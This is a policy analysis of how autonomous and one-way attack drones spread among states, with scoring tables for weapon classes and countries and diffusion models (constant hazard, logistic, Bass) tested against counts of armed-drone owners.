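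Autonomy is also hard to demonstrate, because video of a strike rarely shows whether a pilot or the software chose the target. Foreign governments have to rely on makers' claims, private briefings or their own tests. States with officers or companies in Ukraine will therefore learn what works earlier than states that only watch the footage, and autonomous weapons may spread first among Ukraine's and Russia's partners.

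### One design in three armies

Iran's Shahed-136 shows how quickly a simple weapon can spread after its use in a war draws attention to it. It is a one-way attack drone that flies to coordinates its crew enters before launch. It is slow and noisy, but it can fly well over 1,000 kilometres and needs no runway or pilot. Estimates of its manufacturing cost range from about $20,000 to $50,000. The basic version is not autonomous, because people choose where it strikes.

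Russia could not make drones like Iran's Shahed in quantity when it invaded Ukraine, so it got them from Iran and first used them in the war in September 2022. Iran then supplied what Russia needed to build its own version, the Geran-2, at a factory in Tatarstan. Leaked documents suggest that Russia agreed to pay about $193,000 per drone in an order for 6,000, several times the estimated cost of making one. The extra money presumably covered technology and training. A forecaster who relied on the manufacturing cost would have underestimated what Russia paid.

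Russia kept changing the design of its attack drones. In a raid on 28 August 2026 it sent 96 of them, about 70% jet-powered, according to Kryzhanivska. Zoria (2026) reports in *Ukraine's jet-drone kill rate just hit 55%* that Ukraine was shooting down 55% of the jet drones by late September, and that Zelenskyy said internal Russian documents showed plans to spend $12 billion on jet drones and loitering munitions in 2027. Both figures come from the Ukrainian side. Ukrainian officers have also reported finding Shahed-type drones with cameras and onboard computers that could recognise targets. If they are right, Russia can add autonomy to an airframe that it already builds in large numbers and has crews trained to launch.

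The United States, which had been sanctioning Iran for decades, then copied Iran's Shahed one-way drone. SpektreWorks, an Arizona company, developed the American version, LUCAS, which costs about $35,000 per drone. The Pentagon displayed it in July 2025 and announced a squadron in the Middle East that December. US forces first used LUCAS in combat on 28 February 2026, at the start of the war against Iran. Iran fired its own Shaheds at Israel and at Gulf states that host American bases, so both sides were using versions of the same design.

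Aircraft and cruise missiles did most of the American damage, so the use of LUCAS is better evidence of how easily a military can adopt such a drone than of how much the drone adds. A little over three years passed between Russia's first strike and the American squadron. Adoption-capacity theory predicts this speed for a cheap weapon that requires little reorganisation, as does the Gillis' argument about simple, expendable weapons. The case fits poorly with Waltz's expectation that states copy the most capable power, because here the United States, the most capable power, copied others.

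### Were drones decisive between states?

In 2016 Horowitz, Kreps and Fuhrmann judged that armed drones would not play a decisive role in wars between states. "Decisive" can mean that a weapon was enough to win, or that its owner would have lost, or won much less, without it. Their judgement has held in both wars under the first meaning, but Nagorno-Karabakh is an exception under the second if Hecht's reading is correct. They wrote that drones would "rarely" be winning weapons, so one exception against a badly equipped defender does not refute them.

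Their point about air defences was right for the aircraft they had in mind, and the TB2's later history in Ukraine is good evidence for it, but it was a poor guide to the cheaper drones that came next. Armies in Ukraine lose most of the small drones they launch but keep launching them because each one costs so little. One-way drones can be useful even when the defender hits them. CNAS describes Russia sending them to use up Ukraine's anti-aircraft missiles and reveal the launchers before more expensive missiles arrive. Vulnerability matters much less when the drone costs less than the missile that destroys it, although cheap interceptor drones are now helping defenders again.

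Analysts still dispute how much the small drones have achieved. The RUSI researchers estimated in early 2025 that the drones accounted for 60 to 70% of Russia's damaged and destroyed equipment. Fried calls the change a tactical revolution. Amos Fox, cited in the Marine Corps Association's *What Military Revolution?*, considers drones strategically irrelevant in long land wars because they cannot take or hold ground. His standard is too strict, since artillery cannot hold ground either but has decided many campaigns. Ukraine has been short of soldiers and shells for much of the war, and drones have probably done a great deal to slow Russia's advance. After nearly five years, though, they have not won the war for either side.

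## Scoring autonomous weapons and the states that might field them

In 2018, Horowitz adapted adoption-capacity theory to AI. The theory covers innovations that have already changed how militaries fight, and no use of AI had yet done so. He treated AI as an enabler, like the combustion engine, which armies put into tanks, lorries and aircraft. Small drones spread through both armies in Ukraine within a few years, but pilotless fighters may take far longer. A forecaster should therefore score each kind of weapon separately instead of giving AI a single score.

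AI also makes the theory's cost question harder to answer. Training the software can take a lot of computing power, but running it takes far less, so a state that obtains a trained model avoids much of the expense.

### Two scenarios and a third route

In Horowitz's first scenario, military uses of AI stay close to commercial products. Companies sell the technology abroad or copy one another for profit, and researchers publish much of their work. Google, for example, released its machine-learning software TensorFlow to the public in 2015. Horowitz thought companies in Brazil, Germany, Japan and Singapore could become leaders or fast followers. No military could then stay far ahead in quality, so militaries would compete on numbers and on how well they reorganised. He compared this to the late nineteenth century, when many countries competed in steel and chemicals.

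In the second scenario, the uses that matter most need research that only militaries do, or computing power that only the richest can afford. Horowitz's main example is software that manages a whole battle at machine speed, which few companies have reason to develop. Even ordinary image recognition needs extra protection in war, because an enemy will try to jam, hack or deceive it. Rivals would have to steal such systems or reinvent them, so the leaders would keep their advantage longer. Power would shift mainly among countries such as the United States, China and Russia.

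A weapon that depends on exclusive military research can also spread if the state that did the research sells it. The Harpy's library of radar signals has no civilian use, yet RUSI lists six countries that have the weapon: Azerbaijan, China, India, Israel, South Korea and Turkey. Horowitz mentions trade only briefly, as a slow and deliberate way for AI to spread. Given the experience with armed drones, trade deserves as much weight as his two scenarios.

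His battle-management example may also be less exclusive than he supposed. Ukrainian civilians developed GIS Arta without help from the defence industry. The software logs a target and picks the artillery piece best placed to hit it. But matching guns to targets is only a small part of running a battle, so the evidence on this kind of software is mixed.

### Three classes of weapon

RUSI sorts autonomous weapons into three classes: minimum viable product, military off the shelf, and boutique. It drew on published sources and interviews with three experts, so its ratings of proliferation risk are informed judgements.

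A minimum viable product is the simplest version of something that works. In this class, people build weapons from commercial parts and free software. RUSI gives the example of hobbyists who built cat flaps that recognise when a cat is carrying prey and stay locked. One of the hobbyists learned to code for the purpose. Using the same method, Islamic State fighters in Mosul would have needed software to recognise just two kinds of tank, because only the Iraqi army had tanks in the city. The Ukrainian company Saker makes software that recognises military vehicles but does not have to tell a Russian tank from a Ukrainian one, because an operator directs the drone's flight.

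The evidence from 2025 and 2026 favours the commercial scenario for this class. Ukrainian military intelligence examined the V2U, a Russian drone that it says chooses its own targets, and found a Chinese-made minicomputer built around a module from the American chipmaker Nvidia. Computing costs hardly matter, since a program that recognises vehicles is tiny compared with a chatbot. If a drone with guidance costs $600, 10,000 of them cost $6 million, which almost any government can afford.

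Military off-the-shelf weapons are finished products that a government can order. They include the Harpy, the Turkish Kargu-2 and the Blowfish A2, a Chinese drone that the United Arab Emirates reportedly bought in 2018. The Emirati company Halcon offers the Hunter 2S, a group of munitions that divide up targets an operator has selected. Prices start at about $35,000 each, roughly what the Russian Lancet and the American LUCAS cost, and published estimates for a Harpy reach several hundred thousand dollars. At the lowest price, a first stock of 500 would cost $17.5 million, and an army that fired 50 a day would spend $175 million in 100 days.

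States can easily buy the airframes, but they can be less sure that the weapons will operate autonomously. The Lancet's maker says the weapon can find and hit a target by itself, and a captured one contained a computer suited to processing video, but footage of its attacks usually shows a person steering. The Israeli firm Elbit says a person must approve every attack by its Lanius quadcopter. These weapons are spreading mostly by sale, and many buyers will have to add or unlock the autonomous mode themselves.

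Boutique weapons are complex systems that cost billions of dollars to develop. Most current examples are uncrewed jets that would fly alongside manned fighters, such as the US Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft, China's FH-97A and Turkey's Kızılelma. American officials have aimed for a price of $25–30 million per aircraft, so 24 would cost about $670 million, not counting bases and crews.

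In 2024 RUSI expected such aircraft to need about another decade unless a war or similar shock sped up their development. The first two American prototypes flew in August and October 2025, sooner than that forecast might have suggested, but having a trained squadron ready takes much longer than reaching a first test flight. The Air Force also intends people to authorise the use of weapons, so the aircraft may enter service without being autonomous weapons. The evidence for this class still favours the second scenario, because a commercial AI company can't supply a stealth airframe or a combat engine.

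The table turns these differences into scores. A question mark means that reasonable scorers would differ.

| | Minimum viable product | Military off the shelf | Boutique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples | Small drones with Saker-type software | Harpy, Kargu-2, Lancet | Collaborative Combat Aircraft, FH-97A, Kızılelma |
| Price of one | Hundreds to a few thousand dollars | $35,000 to several hundred thousand dollars | $25–30 million for the American aircraft |
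| Money required | Low | Medium (?) | High |
| Organisational change required | Low (?) | Low (?) | Medium (?) |
| Industrial skill needed to build it | Low | Medium | High |
| Availability from sellers | High | Medium (?) | Low (?) |
| How it is likely to spread | Fast, by imitation | Fairly fast, by sale | Slowly, with lasting leads |

The money score for off-the-shelf weapons depends on whether the buyer wants only enough to show in parades or enough to fight a war. The seller score depends on whether the seller must include the autonomous mode with the weapon. The seller score for boutique aircraft could rise if Turkey exports the Kızılelma as freely as it exported the TB2.

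Organisational change is the hardest row to score. In *Exploring the Disruptive Impact of Lethal Autonomous Weapon System Diffusion*, a doctoral thesis on Southeast Asia, Wyatt expected the change required to be low for a military that copies another's methods and medium for one that develops its own. An army that adds a few munitions to its artillery needs to change little, while one that revises thousands of cheap drones every few weeks, as Ukraine does, needs new units and a different relationship with its suppliers. The "medium" score for boutique aircraft assumes that they assist pilots. Aircraft meant to replace pilots would score high.

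### How much cheaper software helps

AI models now write much of the code that engineers used to write by hand. Suppose a weapon takes 12 months of programming and 36 months of testing, integration, training and approvals. If programming becomes ten times faster, the total falls from 48 months to about 37, a saving of 22%. If an army at war cuts everything except programming to six months, the same speedup reduces its total from 18 months to about seven, a saving of 60%. Faster programming therefore saves a larger share of the time where people already accept more risk.

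Some of the remaining work is also hard to automate. Wyatt gives the example of a torpedo that waits in a capsule for enemy ships. Its makers must give it data on those ships before a war begins, and even defence firms may be unable to get enough. RUSI thinks that small states probably cannot collect training data for every target a weapon might meet, except in narrow settings such as Mosul. It also doubts that learning from a few examples would defeat some kinds of camouflage. Simulation may help, but only if the simulated enemy behaves like the real one.

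Integration means making the weapon useful to the rest of the force. RUSI reports that regional commanders in Saudi Arabia allegedly bought armed drones without an overall plan, and the result was haphazard. Autonomy may also add little to what a military already does well. Russian guns in Ukraine have hit targets within five minutes of a drone finding them, and most of that time goes on loading, aiming and the shell's flight, which software can't shorten much.

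Commanders also have to trust the weapon. Horowitz argues that their trust depends partly on whether a technology is predictable and explainable, and neural networks are often hard to explain. Research on the Royal Navy from The Republic of Agora (2026) finds that the main barriers to fielding early versions of new systems are institutional and commercial, including personal liability for officials who run projects. These officials have a reason to hesitate, because they may have to answer for approving a faulty weapon but rarely lose their careers over a year's delay.

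Cheaper software brings simple autonomous weapons within reach of more states and lets engineers update them faster. It helps a careful peacetime military much less, because most of that military's delays come from testing and approval. The gap between cautious and careless adopters is therefore likely to widen.

### Wyatt's study of Indonesia and Singapore

Wyatt's thesis is the most direct application of Horowitz's theory to autonomous weapons. He examined how Indonesia and Singapore, the two largest military spenders in Southeast Asia, would respond once another state had convincingly demonstrated such weapons. He assumed that neither could be the first mover. His evidence stops in mid-2019.

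He used five criteria. The first three are the threats that shape a state's military plans, its resources (spending, domestic arms industry and access to foreign sellers) and Horowitz's organisational capital. To these he added public acceptance and the ability to develop or copy a way of using the weapon.

| Criterion | Indonesia | Singapore |
|---|---|---|
| Threats | Mainly internal unrest, terrorism and piracy | Terrorism, piracy and larger neighbours |
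| Financial capacity | Medium | Medium |
| Domestic arms industry | Low | High |
| Access to foreign arms | Medium | Medium |
| Investment in experiments | Low | High |
| Public acceptance | Expected | Expected |
| Record of copying foreign methods | Weak but improving | Strong |

Indonesia's problem was more organisational than financial. Its presidents wanted a maritime power, but the dominant army cared most about holding the country together, and the navy and air force remained in supporting roles. The country had chronically underinvested in research, and its defence university's journal contained no articles on autonomous weapons. In 2016 the head of Pindad, the state arms maker, thought the industry would need five to ten years to produce advanced systems that could compete abroad.

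Indonesia bought arms from many suppliers, with the top three accounting for only 45% of its imports, because its leaders remembered American and British embargoes. It also insisted that foreign sellers share technology. Wyatt thought this demand might block purchases of autonomous weapons, but he noted that it had already helped Pindad develop a medium tank with a Turkish firm.

Singapore had a small, ageing population and a government that consistently spent 3–4% of national income on defence. It had used unmanned patrol boats since 2005 and was building automated watchtowers that needed a third fewer people. It had reorganised its forces three times by adapting Israeli and American ideas. Its weakness was a cautious, top-down culture that favoured gradual improvement over disruptive change.

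Wyatt concluded that Singapore had a much higher capacity than Indonesia and would probably succeed with limited adoption, starting with less advanced systems that would not alarm its neighbours. He advised Indonesia to stay neutral at first, work with other Southeast Asian states and buy remotely piloted drones from abroad. If Indonesia did adopt autonomous systems, he thought it would do best with machines controlled by human supervisors.

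Several of these scores rest on thin evidence. Wyatt found no opinion surveys that included Indonesians or Singaporeans, so he inferred public acceptance from drone regulations, official statements and the absence of protest. He also replaced Horowitz's measure of organisational age, the years since a lost war or change of regime, with relations between officers and civilian leaders. Firm civilian control gives Singapore steady funding, but Wyatt says that top-down management has also stifled disruptive ideas, so it is unclear whether that control should raise or lower the score.

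### What the two countries did next

Wyatt's forecast for autonomous weapons has not been clearly tested, but armed drones offer a partial test. According to Drone Wars UK, Indonesia's six Chinese CH-4s became operational in 2021. Wyatt had named the CH-4 as a good fit for Indonesia, though the purchase was probably under way as he wrote. In September 2022 Indonesia cancelled the Black Eagle, its home-built armed drone. That is consistent with Wyatt's low rating of the country's arms industry, but elsewhere in his thesis he credited Indonesia with the capacity to produce its own unmanned combat vehicles.

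Indonesia then turned to Turkey, signing for 12 Anka-S drones in 2023 and receiving the first in September 2025. A separate agreement for 60 TB3s and 12 Akincis would bring the Turkish total to 84. Wyatt had not discussed Turkey among the main developers active in the region, but he had suggested that Indonesia might one day build unmanned weapons under licence with another middle power, much as it had done with the tank. The barrier he saw in Indonesia's demand for technology proved weak because Turkish firms were willing to share production with their customers.

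He also saw Russia as a possible source of advanced aircraft, because Indonesia had agreed to buy Su-35 fighters. Indonesia dropped that deal in 2021 and ordered French Rafales in 2022.

Singapore, meanwhile, does not appear on Drone Wars UK's list of states with armed medium-altitude drones. Wyatt had predicted that it would avoid arming its longer-range drones for fear of provoking its neighbours. Singapore has the higher capacity of the two states but none of these weapons, while the other has ordered dozens. Ranking the two by capacity alone would have got the order wrong. Wyatt did better because he also considered what each government wanted.

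The result is stronger evidence about buying than about fielding. Indonesia has not yet shown that it can crew, maintain and use so many aircraft together, which is what a disjointed military would find hardest.

### Eight states compared

The next table scores eight states on the same scale as the weapons and adds a column for motive, which combines threat with any political restraint. To field a class of weapon, a state should match that class's requirements for money and organisational change, and either have the industrial skill to build the weapon or find a seller. Adding the scores would hide a shortfall in one of these requirements, and money can't make up for an army that refuses to change.

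| State | Money | Organisational capital | Industrial skill | Access to sellers | Motive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | High | Medium (?) | High | High | High |
| China | High | Medium (?) | High | Low | High |
| Turkey | Medium | High (?) | High (?) | Medium | Medium |
| Ukraine | Medium (?) | High | Medium | High | High |
| Germany | High | Medium (?) | High | High | Medium (?) |
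| Singapore | High (?) | Medium (?) | Medium | High | Medium |
| Indonesia | Medium | Low (?) | Low | High | Low (?) |
| Sudan | Low | Low | Low | Medium (?) | High |

**United States.** The Pentagon requested $13.4 billion for autonomous systems in its 2026 budget. American firms build systems ranging from LUCAS to the Collaborative Combat Aircraft, allies can supply what they do not, and the prospect of war with China provides the motive. The score for organisational capital is disputed. The Marine Corps gave up $16 billion of proven equipment, including its tanks, to become a lighter force, which RUSI calls a rare case of radical change in peacetime. But the military declined to fund production of the X-47B, a drone that could land on a carrier by itself. Scoring each service separately would be better.

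**China.** In 2021 a Chinese institute revealed a truck that launches 48 loitering munitions, and in September 2025 the military paraded several large uncrewed combat aircraft through Beijing. China has the money and factories to arm itself without foreign sellers, most of which are closed to it. Its aims towards Taiwan, and American plans to resist them, give it a strong motive. Its army reorganised its commands in 2016 but has not fought a major war since 1979, and Drone Wars UK finds no indication that China has carried out drone strikes in a conflict. Autocrats may like weapons that need few trusted people, but they may equally dislike weapons that act without orders.

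**Turkey.** The Turkish army received its first six TB2s in March 2016 and was using them against Kurdish militants by September. That speed supports a high score for organisational capital, though introducing a small fleet of piloted drones is only a modest test of it. Baykar, the manufacturer, says its Kızılelma shot down a jet-powered target in November 2025. A sceptic would lower the industrial score because the Kızılelma relies on Ukrainian engines. Turkey has less money than the largest powers, and American sanctions limit what it can import. The Kurdish insurgency has wound down, but export earnings and regional rivalries still give Turkey reasons to continue.

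**Ukraine** scores high on motive and organisational capital because it is at war. Its programmes range from mass-produced drones with terminal guidance to long-range strike drones, and foreign partners supply equipment. It produces good software but imports many chips and motors. Its money score depends on whether one counts allied aid, which donor governments could reduce.

**Germany.** In 2025 the German army began trials of loitering munitions from two domestic start-ups, Helsing and Stark. Germany has also ordered eight SeaGuardian drones from the United States for €1.9 billion. It clearly has the money, industry and suppliers it needs. But a strict scorer could give it a low organisational score, because it decided to buy armed drones only in 2022 and some of its Israeli-made Herons were still in Israel in early 2026. Russia's invasion of Ukraine has strengthened Germany's motive to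 field autonomous weapons, but successive governments have rejected weapons outside human control.

In October 2025, **Singapore's** navy launched the first of six Multi-Role Combat Vessels, which will act as bases for unmanned craft. Wyatt rated Singapore's finances as medium, the same as Indonesia's, but Singapore has since raised its order for American F-35 fighters to 20, so a high score seems fairer. Its industry is the best in Southeast Asia but modest by world standards. Singapore has a reason to automate because its pool of conscripts is shrinking, but its wish not to alarm its neighbours holds it back. Scorers will differ on organisational capital depending on whether they stress its successful reforms or its caution.

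**Indonesia.** The Turkish orders show adequate money and excellent access to sellers, but the Black Eagle's cancellation shows weak industry. In 2018 Indonesia displayed a prototype sentry gun with limited autonomy. Wyatt's evidence supports a low score for organisational capital, though he noted that younger officers seemed more open to new ideas. Motive is also debatable, because the army worries mostly about internal threats, while recent purchases suggest that its leaders also want the standing of a regional power.

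**Sudan.** All sides in the civil war use armed drones. Drone Wars UK reports signs of Iranian Mohajer-6s and Chinese Wing Loongs in the country, and of Turkish Akincis supplied directly in late 2024. Sudan is poor and has divided forces and little advanced industry, but the war gives it a strong reason to seek autonomous weapons. Its access to sellers depends on foreign sponsors. Satellite images from 2026 show Akincis at a remote Egyptian base, and analysts can't tell whether they belong to Egypt or to Sudan's army.

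On these scores, all eight states could field a minimum viable product. All except Sudan could also field off-the-shelf weapons, and Sudan could if a sponsor paid. The United States, China and Germany could field boutique aircraft, and Singapore could if Washington agreed to sell. The American and Chinese results do not test the method, because both programmes were public before anyone assigned the scores.

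Turkey is a better test. It doesn't meet the money requirement for boutique aircraft, but it is flying one, the Kızılelma. If it fields the Kızılelma in trained units, either the requirement is too high or Turkish firms can build such aircraft far more cheaply than American firms can.

Indonesia's result depends on one disputed score, which is how much organisational change off-the-shelf weapons require. If the score is medium rather than low, Indonesia drops out of that group and would probably own the weapons without fielding them. Evidence from its new drone units, such as how often the Ankas fly and who maintains them, would help show which score is right before Indonesia buys anything autonomous.

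## Turning scores into probabilities and dates

Scores separate likely adopters from unlikely ones, but they give no dates. To say that Indonesia has a 5% chance of fielding an autonomous weapon by the end of 2030, a forecaster also needs the rate at which states have adopted something comparable and a rule for raising or lowering that rate for Indonesia.

### Three models of spread

A hazard rate is the probability that a state without a weapon acquires it in a given year. The simplest model keeps this rate constant. If N states could acquire the weapon, A₀ already have it and h is the hazard, the number of owners after t years is:

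A(t) = N − (N − A₀) × e^(−ht)

This model assumes that every state without the weapon is equally likely to acquire it next year, whatever other states have done. It therefore predicts the most new owners at the start, when most states still lack it.

The logistic S-curve makes the opposite assumption, that states adopt only because others have. Its growth depends on a rate r and a ceiling K, the number of states that will ever adopt:

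dA/dt = r × A × (1 − A/K)

While A is small, the last term is close to 1 and growth is almost exponential. Growth is fastest when A is half the ceiling, and the second half of the curve mirrors the first.

The third model combines the two. The marketing scholar Frank Bass devised it to forecast first purchases of household goods, and Bass (1969) tested it on eleven of them. If F is the share of eventual adopters who have already adopted, the hazard is:

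h(t) = p + q × F(t)

Here p is the rate of independent adoption and q measures imitation. Setting q to zero gives a constant hazard, and setting p to zero gives the logistic curve. New adoptions peak after ln(q/p) / (p + q) years. Typical values for consumer goods are about 0.03 for p and 0.38 for q, which puts the peak at roughly six years. There is little reason to expect the same values for weapons, because a state may need a foreign government's permission to buy them.

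For weapons, p would cover a state that builds a munition for its own war, and q would cover one that buys because a rival did. Annual counts cannot reliably separate the two, because five governments reacting to the same war produce the same numbers as five copying one another.

In their basic form, all three models also assume that adopters never give up the weapon, although Jordan apparently did. *The dynamics of innovation diffusion* (Langrené, Liu and colleagues, 2026) surveys versions that relax such assumptions. One subtracts adopters who leave. Another multiplies the whole hazard by a term for price changes, a natural way to represent a cheap new seller.

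### Adjusting the hazard for one state

Langrené and colleagues also describe a version for comparing countries, in which national characteristics determine each country's coefficients. A forecaster with only high, medium and low scores can do something cruder and multiply a common hazard by a factor for each score. The probability that state i adopts within t years is then:

P = 1 − e^(−hᵢt), where hᵢ = h × motive × organisation × access

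For off-the-shelf autonomous munitions, we assume for illustration a common hazard of 2.5% a year. A high score doubles the hazard, a low score halves it and a medium score leaves it unchanged. A state's access score is the higher of its scores for industrial skill and for sellers.

| State | Motive × organisation × access | Hazard per year | Probability within four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 1 × 1 × 2 | 5% | 18% |
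| Singapore | 1 × 1 × 2 | 5% | 18% |
| Indonesia | ½ × ½ × 2 | 1.25% | 5% |
| Sudan, if a sponsor pays | 2 × ½ × 1 | 2.5% | 10% |

Money is still required, so if the chance that a sponsor pays for Sudan's munitions is one in three, Sudan's probability falls to about 3%.

The factors of 2 and 0.5 are invented. Researchers could estimate better ones from data on armed drones, since *Droning On* links demand for them to territorial disputes and terrorism. Disagreements over scores would still change the forecasts substantially. If Germany's motive is scored high instead of medium, its probability rises from 18% to 33%. The forecaster also has to rescale the results so that the average hazard across all states returns to 2.5%. Otherwise the individual forecasts will add up to more adopters than the overall forecast allows.

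### A test on armed drones

Drone Wars UK counted 26 states with armed drones in May 2022 and 48 in March 2025, 34 months later. Out of 193 UN members, the number without them fell from 167 to 145. The hazard was therefore:

h = ln(167 / 145) / 2.83 ≈ 0.050, or about 5% a year

If the same hazard holds for another 20 months, to November 2026, the projection is 193 − 145 × e^(−0.050 × 1.67), or about 60 owners. A logistic curve through the same two counts, with a ceiling of 120, has a growth rate of 0.31 and reaches about 63 by then. A Bass curve with that ceiling and p set at 0.03 gives a number between the two.

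| Method | Owners predicted for November 2026 | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 60 | 6 too many |
| Logistic curve, ceiling of 120 | 63 | 9 too many |
| Bass model, ceiling of 120 | 62 | 8 too many |
| March 2025 owners plus the four named states due by 2026 | 52 | 2 too few |
| Actual list | 54 | |

The actual list includes Kosovo, which is not a UN member. Without it, the count is 53. Either way, about six states acquired armed drones, whereas the constant hazard implied nearly 12 and the logistic curve 15. Adding up announced contracts gave a better forecast than any of the models.

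Chance explains some of the error. If each of the 145 states had an independent 8% chance of acquiring armed drones in those 20 months, six or fewer would acquire them about one time in twenty. The 5% hazard was also uncertain, because it came from only 22 acquisitions. A true hazard from about 3% to 7.5% could plausibly have produced that many.

Late and altered orders explain some more of the gap. Besides Angola's delay and Taiwan's unarmed aircraft, tax problems held up two drones that Turkey was donating to Bosnia. Thailand expected its Israeli drones before 2025, and it is still unclear whether they will carry weapons. If all four states had received armed aircraft on time, the total would have been 58. But the 5% rate already reflected a normal amount of delay, so these orders cannot explain the whole gap.

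The larger mistake was to treat an exceptional period as normal. Drone Wars UK's *Armed drones proliferation update* (2022) added five states in just under a year, or a hazard of about 3%. The rate then rose to 5% as Turkish deliveries spread, and has since fallen to about 2.5%. The constant-hazard model assumed that the peak rate would continue. The logistic curve did worse because it put the fastest growth at 60 owners, half its ceiling. It therefore predicted that purchases would speed up at the point when they slowed down.

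Changing the ceiling would not have fixed the forecast, because ceilings from 80 to 193 all give too many owners for November 2026, between 60 and 66. But by March 2035, the same curves give anywhere from 79 to 159 owners. A forecaster can therefore pass a short-term test with a ceiling that is badly wrong.

### An illustration for autonomous munitions

Nobody publishes a reliable count of the states that field autonomous weapons, so the numbers below are illustrative. They cover finished munitions that governments can buy and that search for and choose their own targets. A state counts if it has fielded the autonomous mode.

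We assume ten states meet this test at the end of 2026. Six are the states that RUSI lists as having the Harpy. The other four allow for cases such as Russia, which may have fielded something similar without leaving clear evidence. The annual hazards come from three periods in the spread of armed drones: about 1% in the 2010s, 5% from 2022 to 2025, and 2.5% since then. The ceiling rows use a logistic curve with armed drones' growth rate of 0.31, and the other rows use a constant hazard among 193 states.

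| What varies | Assumption | Owners at the end of 2026 | Owners at the end of 2030 | New owners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (central case) | Hazard of 2.5% | 10 | 27 | 17 |
| Supply | Few sellers include the autonomous mode: 1% | 10 | 17 | 7 |
| Supply | A seller as willing as Turkey has been with drones: 5% | 10 | 43 | 33 |
| Supply | Such a seller appears at the end of 2028: 1%, then 5% | 10 | 31 | 21 |
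| Definition | Only the six Harpy owners count at the start | 6 | 24 | 18 |
| Definition | Automatic defences of ships and bases also count | 40 | 55 | 15 |
| Ceiling | 60 states will ever adopt | 10 | 25 | 15 |
| Ceiling | All 193 will eventually adopt | 10 | 31 | 21 |

The 2030 total depends most on the definition, ranging from 24 to 55 states, almost entirely because the definition changes how many states already qualify. The number of new owners depends most on supply, ranging from 7 to 33. The ceiling makes little difference by 2030 but would have the largest effect on a forecast for 2045.

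A forecaster with limited time should first settle the definition of an autonomous weapon and then study sellers. Israel alone has five major manufacturers of loitering munitions, according to INSS's *Loitering Munitions (Explosive UAVs)*, so the main question is whether sellers include the autonomous mode.

For weapons that target people, the starting number of adopters may be zero. A logistic curve that starts at zero stays there, because there is nobody to imitate, so a forecaster has to use a constant hazard or a Bass curve with p above zero.

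To turn the table into a dated probability, the forecaster has to weight the supply cases. If the weights are 30% for the 1% hazard, 50% for 2.5% and 20% for 5%, the chance that at least 30 states field these munitions by 31 December 2030 is about 35%. Reaching 30 states requires 20 new owners. That is almost impossible at the lowest hazard, has roughly a 30% chance at the middle one and is nearly certain at the highest. Someone who expects Turkish firms to sell autonomy as readily as they sold the TB2 would put more weight on the 5% case and get a much higher probability.

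### How to score a forecast

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the probability a forecaster gave and the outcome, which is 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. A perfect score is 0, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

Of the four states that Drone Wars UK expected to start operating armed drones by 2026, only Angola still has none. Suppose a forecaster in March 2025 had given each a 90% chance. The squared error would be 0.01 for each of the three successes and 0.81 for Angola, for an average score of 0.21. A forecast of 75% for each state would have scored slightly better, at 0.19. A forecaster who ignored the contracts and gave each state the 8% chance implied by the constant hazard would have scored 0.64.

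When events are rare, even a forecast with no skill can score well. Across the 145 states without armed drones in March 2025, giving every state a probability of either 8% or zero scores 0.041. A forecast shows skill only if it beats a simple baseline like these. Giving 80% to the four states with contracts due and 3% to the rest would have scored 0.026, nearly 40% better, though this is easy to work out in hindsight.

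Most published predictions give no probabilities, so scoring them takes some interpretation. *Every Country Will Have Armed Drones Within 10 Years* (Tucker, Defense One, 2014) amounts to a prediction of 100% for each of 193 countries. In March 2025, 145 of them still had no armed drones, which gives the prediction a Brier score of 0.75, where lower is better. Answering 50% for every country would have scored 0.25.

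The article opened with a different prediction, that virtually every country would be "able to build or acquire" such drones. That was much more accurate, since even the Maldives now has them and Turkey seems willing to sell to almost anyone. It is also hard to score, because we can't observe whether a country could get drones until it does. The roboticist Noel Sharkey, whom Tucker quoted, did predict that every country would have them. The best forecast in the article came from Mary Cummings, a Duke University professor and former Navy pilot, who agreed that most countries could get them but thought it premature to say that they would, because of the expense and the ground stations required.

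Defense Industry Daily's *Armed UAVs Likely to Go from Leading Edge to Global Commodity* called the headline a stretch. It expected every significant military power and many second-tier countries to have armed drones within ten years. It was right about the second-tier countries, but India, Japan and South Korea are still missing from the list of countries with armed drones.

*Predicting Proliferation* (Yusuf, 2009) reviewed predictions of nuclear proliferation from the start of the Cold War and found them persistently inaccurate, mostly because they expected too much of it. Expertise seems to help, though. *Long range subjective probability* (2016) analysed forecasts that experts made in 1988 and 1997 for periods of 5, 10 and 25 years, and found that specialists beat generalists at predicting nuclear proliferation but not changes to national borders.

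### Common errors

The calculations above treat each state's decision as independent, which makes the forecasts look more precise than they are. Governments react to the same wars, buy from the same few sellers and respond to their rivals' purchases. For the 20 months to November 2026, assuming independence gives a standard deviation of about 3.3 around the expected 12 new owners. If states bought in groups of three, the standard deviation would be about 5.6, and a total of six new owners would not be surprising.

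Mixing datasets can cause larger errors than choosing the wrong model. In 2014 Tucker cited a RAND count of 23 countries that had developed or were developing armed drones. Comparing that count with the 26 owners of May 2022 would suggest that only three countries became owners in eight years. EU Non-Proliferation eLearning's *Uncrewed military systems* puts the number of owners in the early 2020s at around 40, although it cites the list that showed 26 in May 2022. Starting from 40 and then switching to the 48 of March 2025 would give a hazard of 1.9% instead of 5%. Only by luck is the resulting forecast of about 52 owners for November 2026 closer to the truth than 60.

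Dates cause similar problems. Montgomery and Sagan (2009) point out in *The Perils of Predicting Proliferation* that the start and end dates of nuclear programmes are ambiguous, and that researchers rarely check whether other dates would change their findings. For armed drones, a forecaster should at least run the analysis separately with the dates of order, delivery and first operational flight.

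An S-curve fitted before its midpoint is misleading, even though the fit usually looks excellent. Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021) explain in *Sigmoids behaving badly* that early data contain plenty of information about the growth rate but almost none about what will eventually slow growth. Estimates of the ceiling tend to be about twice the current level, and estimates of the midpoint tend to be close to the present. *Forecasting* (2020) adds that fitting programs flatten the curve as early and as low as their settings allow.

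A logistic curve that passes exactly through the armed-drone counts of 26, 48 and 54 has a ceiling of about 58, just four more than today. Adding the eight states on the waiting list would bring the total to 62, above that ceiling. Sandberg and colleagues suggest treating such an estimate as a lower bound unless there is reason to think growth will meet strong resistance early. They also found in simulations that knowing the growth rate in advance improved estimates of the ceiling. This supports using the armed-drone growth rate to forecast autonomous weapons, provided the two technologies spread in similar ways.

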